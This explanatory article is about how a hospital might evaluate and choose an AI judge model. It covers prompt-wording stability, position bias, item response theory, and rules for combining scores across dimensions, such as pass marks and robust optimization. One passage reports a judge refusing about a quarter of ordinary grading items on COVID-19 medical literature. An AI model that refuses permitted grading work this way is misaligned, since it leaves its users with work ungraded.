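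Much of the difference between tasks comes from the rating scale. A judge with five possible ratings has more ways to change its verdict than one with two, and most changes in the coherence ratings were of a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues combined ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low," the coherence loss shrank to 0.074. The hospital should therefore run the test on the decision it will make, such as whether an answer scores high enough to send.

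### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Judges also differed widely on coherence:

| Judge | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.978 | 0.892 | −0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | 0.630 | 0.628 | −0.002 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has almost no loss, but only because it was already inconsistent. It gave a different rating 37% of the time when nothing had changed.

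Suppose that with one prompt, a judge gives a certain answer a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in 40%. With another prompt, these percentages are reversed. Two runs with the same prompt agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and two runs with different prompts agree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The loss is only 4 percentage points, even though the judge's usual rating has changed. If a judge without any noise had switched from 4 to 3, the loss would have been 100 points. In general, the expected score for an item is

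ΔJSS = −½ × Σ (p − q)²

where p and q are the probabilities of each rating under the two prompts. Noise spreads both sets of probabilities over several ratings, so the differences between them shrink.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded every result with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which removed 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. The rule isn't neutral, because repeat agreement is itself part of the score. Including the 11 results would reduce the coherence loss to 0.158 and increase the relevance loss to 0.039, but wouldn't change the overall pattern.

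Even among judges above 0.90, the hospital shouldn't choose one just because it has the smallest loss. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost less than Mistral Medium, but Mistral Medium kept more of its ratings when the prompt changed. A better rule would set one minimum for repeat agreement and another for agreement after rewording.

The staff should also run the test in the software they plan to use. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of 50, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement after rewording fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the judge had become less dependable on both measures.

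Refusals need a separate count because a hospital that ignored them could report excellent agreement for a judge that left a quarter of the answers ungraded. On the relevance task, which used medical literature about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 24.7% of the time, while Haiku never refused.

### Do the prompts really mean the same thing?

The test depends on the two prompts having the same meaning, because a judge should change its verdict if the question has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that paired prompts offered the same choices and didn't reverse the question, but nobody independently confirmed that each pair asks for the same judgment. They also ran a check with language models, but they disregard its result because the check used information from the program that generated the prompts. They published all 20 prompts, so readers can compare them.

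They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious errors. Its 75 items did not come from the established benchmarks it named, and it always showed the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. One prompt asked whether a response contained errors while others asked whether it was accurate, which made consistent judges look inconsistent. The new version fixes these problems by using human-labeled items and testing both answer orders, but it covers only English and includes no OpenAI models.

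Subasic and colleagues had three people rate how far the two prompts in each pair asked for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so some pairs probably did differ in meaning. But when ten people graded answers using the same reworded instructions, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, even though this figure also includes disagreement between people. The five judges averaged 0.40 in the main results, and the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. Small differences in meaning are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

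### Swapping the order of answers

A judge that always picks the first answer will have perfect repeat agreement on identical prompts, but every verdict will reverse when the answers swap places.

Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen 3 8B. Its test-retest reliability, which measures how well repeated runs agree, was the highest in their study at 0.992, but its position bias was also the highest at 0.192. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favor the first answer when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Without ties, a bias of 0.192 means the judge favored one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002.

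The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap, is easier to interpret than position bias. If there are no ties, a judge's flip rate must be at least twice its position bias. With a bias of 0.057, Llama 3.3 70B should therefore have flipped at least 11.4% of its verdicts, but Norman and colleagues report a flip rate of 7.7%. Either they calculated the two figures from different verdicts or ties affected the bias. The same problem could affect Qwen's bias of 0.192, so it would be safer to rely on flip rates when choosing a judge.

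Flip rates also depend on how hard the comparisons are. The median flip rate for 16 judges was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. Llama's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 40% lower on JudgeBench. If the hospital wants its judge to choose between similar answers, it should run the swap test on similar answers.

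Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeat runs and both answer orders. When reliability exceeds 0.95, they also advise checking that position bias is below 0.10. That limit is lenient, since a judge just under it could choose the same position both times for a fifth of the pairs. Another option is to use both orders in everyday grading and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of calls. None of this is necessary if the judge grades only one answer at a time.

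Stability under one kind of change doesn't guarantee stability under another. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics from six methods and reported separate results for repeat runs, paraphrases and agreement between judges. Rubrics from Auto-Rubric led to the fewest changed verdicts on repeat runs, but those from AgentEval gave the most stable scores when paraphrased.

### Separating stability from agreement with people

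A stable judge can still be wrong, so *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (February 2026) proposes testing judges in two stages. The first measures stability without human labels, and only judges that pass are then compared with people.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of an answer from the effects of the prompt. The judge grades each answer with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The statistical model is

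P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the estimated quality of the answer, which is the same for all four versions. βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α is how sharply it distinguishes between answers near that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and βₖ.

The first stage uses two measures. Prompt consistency, or C_V, starts with how widely estimated quality varies among answers that received the same score. It measures how much this variation changes from one version of the prompt to another, and it should be at most 0.10. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers instead of uncertainty in the estimates. It should be at least 0.70. For SummEval's summaries, two judges had almost opposite results:

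| Dimension | GPT-4o: C_V | GPT-4o: ρ | Gemini 2.5 Flash: C_V | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o failed only on coherence, which was the only dimension Gemini passed. None of the seven judges in the study passed every dimension of every task.

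The two measures suggest different fixes. A high C_V suggests a problem with the prompt, and more detailed instructions can help. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, detailed instructions reduced its C_V from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason step by step reduced C_V to 0.01. The same changes raised GPT-4o-mini's C_V from 0.11 to 0.47, so the staff would need to retest each candidate after changing the prompt. A low ρ suggests that the scores contain too little information about quality. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ for every judge in the dialogue test.

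Like a correlation, C_V doesn't measure changes in severity. If a new wording lowers every score by one point, C_V stays the same, so the staff should also compare the verdicts directly.

The study's results for judges of generated images show why the second stage is necessary. Every judge had a ρ of at least 0.80 on these tasks, but the correlation between their scores and people's was close to zero. The judges consistently measured something, but apparently not the quality that people saw.

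### Giving the judge a starting point

How much an AI judge's verdicts vary between repeated runs may depend more on how much freedom the judge has than on which model is judging. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale* with a wargame about an AI security incident. Players propose actions, an AI judge sets the minimum roll on a 20-sided die that each action needs to succeed, and the roll determines the result. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and kept the die rolls fixed, so only the judge could change an outcome.

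In one procedure, a rulebook set the target and the judge could adjust it. In the other, the judge set the target alone. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| | Judge adjusts the rulebook's target | Judge sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Two equivalent judges would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with itself on repeat runs. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed only about 3% of outcomes under either procedure, after subtracting the two judges' average repeat noise. Letting the judge set the target alone increased repeat noise by 13 points for Opus and 7 for Gemini.

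The procedure's only advantage is repeatability. Switching procedures changed 4.4% of outcomes beyond repeat noise for Opus and 2.9% for Gemini, which is close to the effect of switching judges. With only nine games, these small differences are uncertain. The game also has no correct rulings, so the more repeatable procedure could be less accurate.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters more. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%) after researchers changed the output format and told it to reason before deciding. Its agreement with other judges ranged from 77% to 90%. But the prompt change was much smaller than Epstein's, since the judge still had the same categories and the same freedom in applying them.

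The hospital could similarly have a program flag any dose above the approved maximum and require the judge to explain any disagreement. Epstein stresses that nobody has yet tested whether the wargame result carries over to rubric grading. The staff would need to repeat the stability test and compare the new verdicts with the clinicians' labels.

### One prompt, an average or the worst prompt

Once the staff know how much the wording matters, they have to decide which prompt's score counts toward the pass mark. Suppose they test two candidates on safety with five wordings and a pass mark of 0.55 for kappa. The scores are invented:

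| | Planned prompt | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Candidate C | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Candidate B is ahead with the planned prompt and on average, but only Candidate C passes with every wording.

The case for testing a single fixed prompt is that the hospital will use only one, so no patient is affected if Candidate B does badly with other wordings. It also takes the least work, and searching for a better prompt may gain little. Subasic and colleagues compared five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. The default prompt ranked only third or fourth, but its correlation with the human ratings was at most 0.02 below the best.

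Searching for the best prompt can also make a judge look better than it is. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports each model's score with its best prompt as well as its average. The best-prompt score is a reasonable way to describe what a model can do, but it is partly luck. If five equally good prompts each have a true agreement of 90% and the staff test them on 300 answers, the highest score will be up to about 2 points too high on average. The staff should check the chosen prompt on different answers and retest the judge whenever someone edits the prompt.

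Averaging can mean two things. The staff can average the candidate's reliability scores, as in the table, which shows how it would do with a typical wording. Or they can run all five prompts on every answer and combine the verdicts, which in effect creates a new evaluator. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts improved the correlation with human ratings:

| Dataset | Best single prompt | Average of five prompts | Verdict shared by more than half |
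|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column appears to leave out answers without a majority verdict. On graded scales, only 59% of answers had a majority verdict, and those are probably the easier cases. Subasic and colleagues also didn't test whether running one prompt five times would have helped as much. Combining verdicts costs about five times as much as using one prompt, and it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes with every wording. But it does show which answers get conflicting grades, and the hospital could send those to a clinician.

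The benefit may be smaller for yes-or-no verdicts, where the default prompt matched the majority verdict 94.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% on graded scales. The staff should still run the test for safety verdicts, because verdicts on the few dangerous answers can change even when overall agreement is high.

Requiring a judge to pass with its worst prompt makes most sense when the staff can't control the wording, for instance because each department will write its own instructions. Wording can also change which system ranks first. When Subasic and colleagues used a judge to rank four models on answers to factual questions, GPT-4o placed between first and third and a Qwen model between first and fourth, depending on the prompt, but on one set of dialogues the ranking was the same with every prompt.

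However, adding wordings, like adding slices, lowers the worst score partly by chance. The staff need to choose a small set in advance and use it for every candidate. Testing only one prompt known to be difficult won't work, because *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst prompt often differs from model to model. The staff should leave out any wording that clinicians think changes the question.

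If one team controls the hospital's prompt, the hospital should apply the pass mark to that exact prompt and treat results from the other wordings as a warning. Candidate B could then pass, but because it scored 0.46 with one wording, the team should retest it after even a minor edit, before it grades any more answers. If departments will write their own prompts, the hospital should choose Candidate C.

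## Turning the dimension scores into one decision

The staff now have a reliability score for each candidate on each dimension and must choose one model. The mean and the minimum can lead to opposite choices, as they did for Candidates A and B. Several other rules fall between them, and scores from six real judges show how the rules differ.

### Six judges on six dimensions

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues gave six judges 56 questions about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, each with a reply from GPT-4o-mini. They used Google Translate to translate every question and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For each version, the judge answered six yes-or-no questions: whether the reply was safe, was helpful, was a refusal, gave warnings, explained itself, and took account of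 cultural cues in the question.

The scores below are Krippendorff's alphas, calculated for each judge as if its verdicts in the six languages came from six raters. They measure how consistently a judge graded the same reply across languages, not how well it agreed with people, because the study had no human labels. The hospital would use agreement with its clinicians instead, but would combine the scores in the same way.

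| | Safety | Helpfulness | Refusal | Warnings | Explanation | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
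| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Llama is the easy choice. It beats GPT-4o-mini, Command A and Haiku on every dimension, and Gemini and Gemma beat it only narrowly, on one or two. But suppose the hospital's assistant is a Llama model, and the staff want a judge from another family. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Gemma have nearly equal means of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.74, but their lowest scores are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.02.

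Gemma's score of 0.02 isn't clearly worse than Gemini's 0.17. Gemma's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched across languages 77% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini, but Gemma gave most replies the same verdict, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Translation errors may also have lowered some of the scores.

### What each rule chooses

Here are the results of six rules. The weighted mean gives safety 40% of the weight and the other five dimensions 12% each. The next column is the mean of a judge's six scores minus half their standard deviation (SD), and the "lowest third" is the average of the judge's two lowest scores.

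| | Mean | Weighted mean | Mean − ½ SD | Lowest third | Minimum | At least 0.60 on every dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Pass |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Fail (1 dimension) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.17 | Fail (1) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.02 | Fail (1) |
| Command A | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.37 | Fail (3) |
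| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.20 | Fail (4) |

The mean is close to what developers usually use. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for judges that agreed well with people overall and were cheap to run. The search tried every combination on a small sample of comparisons, then the best third on a larger sample, then the best third of those on the full set, and cost about $2,000 in total. This method finds a judge with good average agreement efficiently, but the first round could eliminate a combination that is unusually good at one important dimension.

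Without Llama, GPT-4o-mini comes first on four of the five numerical rules. This is entirely due to its cultural sensitivity score, since it doesn't outscore Gemini or Gemma on any other dimension. The weighted mean puts Gemini first because GPT-4o-mini is weak on safety. A small change in the weights is enough to reverse the order. With equal weights, safety counts for 17% of the total, and Gemini overtakes GPT-4o-mini once that rises to about 21%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally. As with weighted kappa, the staff need to choose the weights before they see the scores.

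### The least favorable mix

The five numerical rules are different ways to estimate how well the judge will do if nobody knows which dimensions will matter most.

Suppose wᵢ is the share of the hospital's future decisions that will depend on dimension i, and sᵢ is the judge's score on it. If nearly every reply that the hospital holds back is unsafe, for example, safety will have a large share. If the staff know the shares, they can use the weighted mean, Σ wᵢsᵢ. If they don't, they can decide which mixes of shares are plausible and give each judge the score it would get under the worst of them:

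robust score = lowest value of Σ wᵢsᵢ over all the allowed mixes

This approach is called distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They present the approach as a compromise between trusting one estimate of the probabilities and preparing only for the worst case, which can be too conservative in practice. How cautious the rule is depends on which mixes it allows.

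If the staff allow only equal shares, the robust score is the ordinary mean.

If every mix of weights is allowed, the lowest possible weighted mean equals the lowest dimension score. No weighted mean can be lower than that score, and a mix that puts all the weight on that dimension reaches it. Gemini's score is then 0.17, its score on cultural sensitivity, as if every decision depended on that dimension alone.

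The staff may think that no single dimension could account for more than half of the decisions. With each share capped at one half, the worst mix splits the weight equally between the two lowest scores, because moving any weight to a higher score would raise the total. This gives the average of the lowest third of the scores, which for Gemini is (0.17 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.49. In general, a cap of 1/k gives the average of the k lowest scores. In finance, the corresponding average of the worst outcomes is called conditional value at risk. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes its use in machine learning, where it is the average loss over the fraction of training examples that a model handles worst.

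A third kind of limit restricts how far the whole mix can move away from equal shares. With d dimensions, the chi-square limit is

(1/d) × Σ (d × wᵢ − 1)² ≤ c²

where the staff choose c. At c = 0, only equal shares are allowed. If m is the mean of the judge's scores and σ is their standard deviation (dividing by d), the weighted mean can be rewritten as

Σ wᵢsᵢ = m + (1/d) × Σ (d × wᵢ − 1)(sᵢ − m)

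By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can't be lower than −cσ. The lowest possible value is therefore

m − cσ

and the weights that produce it are

wᵢ = (1/d) × (1 − c(sᵢ − m)/σ)

For Gemini, m is 0.742 and σ is 0.263. With c = 0.5, the worst mix raises the share of cultural sensitivity from 17% to 35% and lowers the share of helpfulness, Gemini's best dimension, to 10%. The score is 0.742 − 0.5 × 0.263, or 0.61. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) derives the same result for losses, where the worst case is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

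The formula works only while none of the weights is negative. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the condition for quantities that should be high, which in this notation is

σ ≥ c × (highest score − m)

All six judges meet it at c = 0.5, but only Gemini and Gemma do at c = 1. At c = 2, the formula gives Llama 0.72, which can't be its worst case because Llama scores at least 0.79 on every dimension.

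Using the formula outside its range can penalize a judge for improving. A judge that scores 0.80 on all six dimensions has a standard deviation of zero, so its score is 0.80 for any value of c. If its helpfulness alone rises to 1.00, the mean minus one standard deviation falls to 0.76. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the related point that the robust version penalizes only downside risk, while a plain variance penalty also penalizes upside variation. Staff who want to use a larger c should calculate the worst mix directly, with no negative weights. The result then moves gradually from the mean to the minimum as c increases. With six dimensions, it reaches the minimum for every judge by c = √5, or about 2.24.

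### Where the idea comes from, and its limits

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the general theory of such decisions. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered it reasonable to minimize the greatest possible expected loss when the probabilities of different situations are unknown. Since higher scores are better, the equivalent rule for scores is to maximize the minimum, which is known as maximin. Wald also showed that, under general conditions, the cautious choice is the best one on average under the least favorable probabilities. A University of St Andrews biography traces the principle to Wald's first paper on the subject and notes a disagreement about how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work.

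Machine learning researchers have used the minimum to train models as well as to choose them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training produced a classifier that was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Training for the worst combination instead, with a strong penalty against overfitting, lowered the average to 96.6% and raised accuracy on the worst combination to 84.6%.

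This large gain for a small loss on average may not carry over to choosing a judge. Training can improve a weak group, but the hospital can only choose among the judges it has. The training method also needed the penalty: in a similar test on photographs of faces, without a strong penalty, it reached 100% on every group in the training data but only 41.1% on the worst group in new pictures. A judge's minimum on the staff's labeled answers can also be misleading, partly because of sampling error.

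Preparing for the worst mix also sacrifices some performance if that mix never arrives. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) found that their method usually improved results on difficult cases but moderately reduced average performance. They note that it may not help when conditions change in a less damaging way.

The rules evaluate each judge under its own worst mix, but the hospital will face the same mix whichever judge it chooses. The minimum compares GPT-4o-mini's score when only safety matters with Gemini's score when only cultural sensitivity does. To compare the judges under the same mix, the staff can calculate the most they could lose by choosing the wrong one. They could lose up to 0.30 by choosing GPT-4o-mini, if only safety mattered, and up to 0.44 by choosing Gemini, if only cultural sensitivity mattered.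 This calculation also favors GPT-4o-mini, but by much less than the minimum scores of 0.50 and 0.17 suggest.

The other problem is that averaging makes literal sense only for some measures. If a judge is wrong on 2% of safety decisions and 10% of clarity decisions, and half of the decisions are of each kind, it will be wrong on 6% overall. Alphas and kappas don't combine this way, so a weighted mean of them is only a rough index. Using the minimum avoids averaging, but it makes sense only if 0.6 on one dimension is as good as 0.6 on another. Separate pass marks avoid both problems. The hospital could require a false-accept rate below 5% on safety and a correlation above 0.6 on clarity, even though it couldn't sensibly average the two figures.

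### What exams show about strict rules

Universities and licensing boards have long faced the same choice between compensatory rules, which let a high mark in one subject make up for a low one in another, and conjunctive rules, which require a student to pass every subject. Setting a pass mark for every dimension is a conjunctive rule, and so is requiring the lowest dimension score to reach a certain level.

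Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, used simulated students to compare these rules, because a real student's true ability is unknown. The simulated students took eight or twelve tests, with grades from 1 to 10, and their observed grades differed from their true ones by some random error. The following results are for rules that required an average of at least 5.5, with different minimum grades on each test:

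| Minimum grade on each test | Qualified students who failed | Unqualified students who passed | All students misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 49% | 10% |
| 4 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| 5 | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |

Hardly any qualified students failed when there was no minimum grade for each test, but almost a third failed when they had to get at least 5.5 on every test. A student with several true grades just above 5.5 can fail because of one unlucky test.

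Yocarini counted students as qualified if their true grades satisfied the rule in question, so the standard for being qualified rises toward the bottom of the table. The published rates imply that only about 7% of students were unqualified under the first rule, so letting through 62% of them led to few errors in total. Under the last rule, well over half were unqualified. The stricter rule can also be more accurate overall. When Yocarini raised the requirement to 6.5, the conjunctive rule misclassified 10% of students and the compensatory rule 23%. But the conjunctive rule still failed 42% of qualified students, compared with 5% for the compensatory rule.

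Results from a real medical exam were less dramatic. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analyzed the marks of 147 students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written tests and a practical one. They estimated that each test alone would fail at most 2% of competent students, and that requiring all three would fail 3.5%. But requiring all three would also catch more of the students who weren't competent. About a third of those who weren't competent in a subject would still pass its test, while only 17% of those who weren't competent in at least one subject would pass all three.

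Möltner and colleagues studied a conjunctive rule, which requires students to pass every test. Kappa between the combined decision and students' true competence was 0.49, almost as high as for the best single test. They found that exam writers' occasional warning that the least reliable test controls the outcome of such a rule was too simple in their case.

Compensation also has theoretical support. As Yocarini explains, the psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1962 that separate cutoffs are not the best rule when scores contain random error, even if the aim is to find people who are truly good enough at everything. If someone gets an excellent mark in algebra and narrowly fails geometry, the algebra mark is evidence that the geometry mark was bad luck. But this works only to the extent that the abilities are correlated. Gemma scores 1.00 on helpfulness and 0.02 on cultural sensitivity,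 so a judge's score on the first is poor evidence about the second. Yocarini advises universities to allow compensation among related courses and less of it in advanced, specialized ones. By the same reasoning, the hospital could let clarity make up for completeness, but not for safety.

Errors also have different consequences in the two settings. Wrongly failing a student may delay that person by a year, while wrongly rejecting a judge does the hospital very little harm if another good one is available. Wrongly admitting a judge can put patients at risk. The hospital can therefore accept more false rejections than a university should, and it should expect them. If a good judge has a 95% chance of passing on each of six dimensions, and these chances are independent, it will pass on all six only 74% of the time.

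The Heidelberg students could retake each test twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that 53% of the unqualified students would eventually pass, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. The hospital would create the same problem if its staff kept making small changes to a failed judge's prompt and retesting it on the same dimension until it passed. They should limit the number of attempts in advance and use newly labeled answers for each one.

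### Objections to the minimum

Choosing by the minimum ignores everything but each judge's lowest score. In the table of real judges, this ranks Haiku above Gemini, 0.20 to 0.17, even though Haiku is more consistent only on cultural sensitivity. Gemini is more consistent on safety, helpfulness, refusal, warnings and explanation, and its lead on explanation is 0.81 to 0.20. Few people who saw all 12 scores would choose Haiku. Averaging the lowest third avoids this mistake because it uses each judge's two lowest scores, giving Gemini 0.49 and Haiku 0.31.

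The minimum also depends heavily on the list of dimensions, as it did for Candidates A and B. If the staff removed cultural sensitivity, Gemini's minimum would rise from 0.17 to 0.80, moving Gemini from fifth place to first, just ahead of Llama at 0.79. The mean also changes with the list, but usually less abruptly. Without cultural sensitivity, Llama would still have the highest mean, but GPT-4o-mini would drop from second place to fourth.

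The minimum is more robust than the mean to duplicated dimensions. If a rubric lists cultural sensitivity twice under different names, that dimension counts double in the mean and GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemini grows from 0.015 to 0.076, while every judge's minimum stays the same. A committee that divides one quality into several can therefore distort the mean without noticing. But the minimum is more vulnerable to someone adding or removing a dimension on which a particular candidate does badly.

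Another objection is that ranking evaluators by their minimum score treats a trivial dimension like a vital one. It puts GPT-4o-mini, whose lowest score is 0.50 on safety, above Gemini, whose lowest score is 0.17 on cultural sensitivity. For replies about violence and self-harm, many hospitals would accept inconsistent verdicts on cultural cues to get consistent verdicts on safety.

Another reason to give cultural sensitivity less influence in this case is that the criterion is vague, so a low score may result from the rubric rather than the judge. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges with one another, their alpha for cultural sensitivity was between −0.04 and 0.03 in every language, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict. The researchers also read a sample of Gemini's verdicts on a different set of questions. Gemini sometimes took the criterion to mean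 that the reply mentioned a culture, and sometimes that it avoided stereotypes.

Rare verdicts can lower a judge's minimum score, as they lower kappa. The same study included 300 questions asking for advice on subjects like finance or for decisions on matters like hiring. On these, Haiku had the highest mean alpha, 0.67, of the five judges with alphas for every dimension. But its alpha for refusal was only 0.16 because refusals were so rare, even though these verdicts matched across languages 99.4% of the time. Ranking judges by their lowest alpha would put Gemini, whose lowest was 0.19 on cultural sensitivity, ahead of Haiku.

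GPT-4o-mini had no alpha on three of the six dimensions for these questions because it gave every reply the same verdict on each. Ignoring the missing scores would reward a judge for never distinguishing between replies. It would be safer to treat such a dimension as untested until the judge has graded a more varied set of replies.

Given these objections, the minimum seems more useful as a warning than as a way to rank judges. The objections don't justify returning to the plain mean, however. The minimum shows the staff which score to examine first, and they can then find out whether the judge, the rubric or the measure made it low.

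### Screening first, then ranking

A compromise is to use pass marks to reject judges and the mean to choose among the rest:

1. Before seeing any scores, set a pass mark for each dimension, with higher marks where errors do more harm.
2. Reject every candidate that misses any of the marks.
3. Rank the remaining candidates by their mean, or by a weighted mean if some dimensions matter more.

A judge's strong scores can then offset its weaker ones only if it meets the pass mark on every dimension. Excellent completeness can make up for adequate clarity, but a judge that falls below the pass mark on safety fails regardless of its other scores.

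Some professional exams combine the two kinds of rule. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) describes licensing tests that require both a sufficient total score and competence on one or a few critical items. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, many healthcare educators believe strongly that students should have to pass every paper, even though psychometric research tends to find compensatory scoring more reliable.

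Wald allowed for a similar arrangement in the general theory. If some errors could kill people and others could only lose money, it may be better to cap the probability of the first kind than to add the two together. The decision-maker then looks for the best option within that limit. This fits the hospital's problem well, because there is no obvious way to decide how many awkward sentences are as bad as one missed overdose.

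The six judges show how much depends on the marks:

| Pass marks | Judges that pass, with their means |
|---|---|
| 0.50 on every dimension | Llama (0.90), GPT-4o-mini (0.76) |
| 0.70 on safety, refusal and warnings; 0.50 on the other three | Llama (0.90) |
| The same, but with cultural sensitivity removed from the list | Llama (0.92), Gemma (0.89), Gemini (0.86) |

With a pass mark of 0.50 on every dimension, GPT-4o-mini is the only alternative to Llama, and it scores exactly 0.50 on safety. Raising the safety mark to 0.70 rules it out. If the staff have decided cultural sensitivity doesn't matter for this use, Gemma and Gemini both pass, and Gemma has the higher mean over the five remaining dimensions. A hospital that can't use Llama would choose GPT-4o-mini, no model or Gemma, depending on what it decided beforehand about safety and cultural sensitivity.

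That sensitivity is uncomfortable, but the mean and the minimum also depend on judgments about what matters. The mean gives every dimension the same weight, and the minimum holds every dimension to the same standard, which makes those judgments harder to see. With written pass marks, a clinician can see that the hospital requires 0.70 on safety and argue that it should be 0.80.

With a pass mark of 0.50, a judge that scores 0.50 on a dimension passes and one that scores 0.49 fails, although the difference means nothing in a test of 56 questions. The staff can reduce this problem by defining a narrow band around each pass mark, collecting more labels for any judge that scores inside the band, and immediately rejecting only judges that score below the band.

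The procedure also works best when the staff apply the pass marks before comparing means. If they first pick the three candidates with the highest means, all three may fail the pass marks while a more even judge in fourth place would have passed. Among the judges other than Llama, a shortlist of the top two by mean would always have included GPT-4o-mini, which fails the stricter mark for safety. When testing every candidate on every dimension is too expensive, the staff can start with the dimension that has the highest pass mark and test the others only on the candidates that pass. The hospital would therefore label the safety answers first.

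## How many human labels the decision needs

A pass mark applies to a judge's true reliability, but the hospital's staff can only estimate that from the answers clinicians have labeled. With few labels, a judge's lowest score depends heavily on luck. This is true of kappa and the other measures too, but the calculations below use accuracy, meaning raw agreement with the clinicians' labels, because its sampling error is easy to work out.

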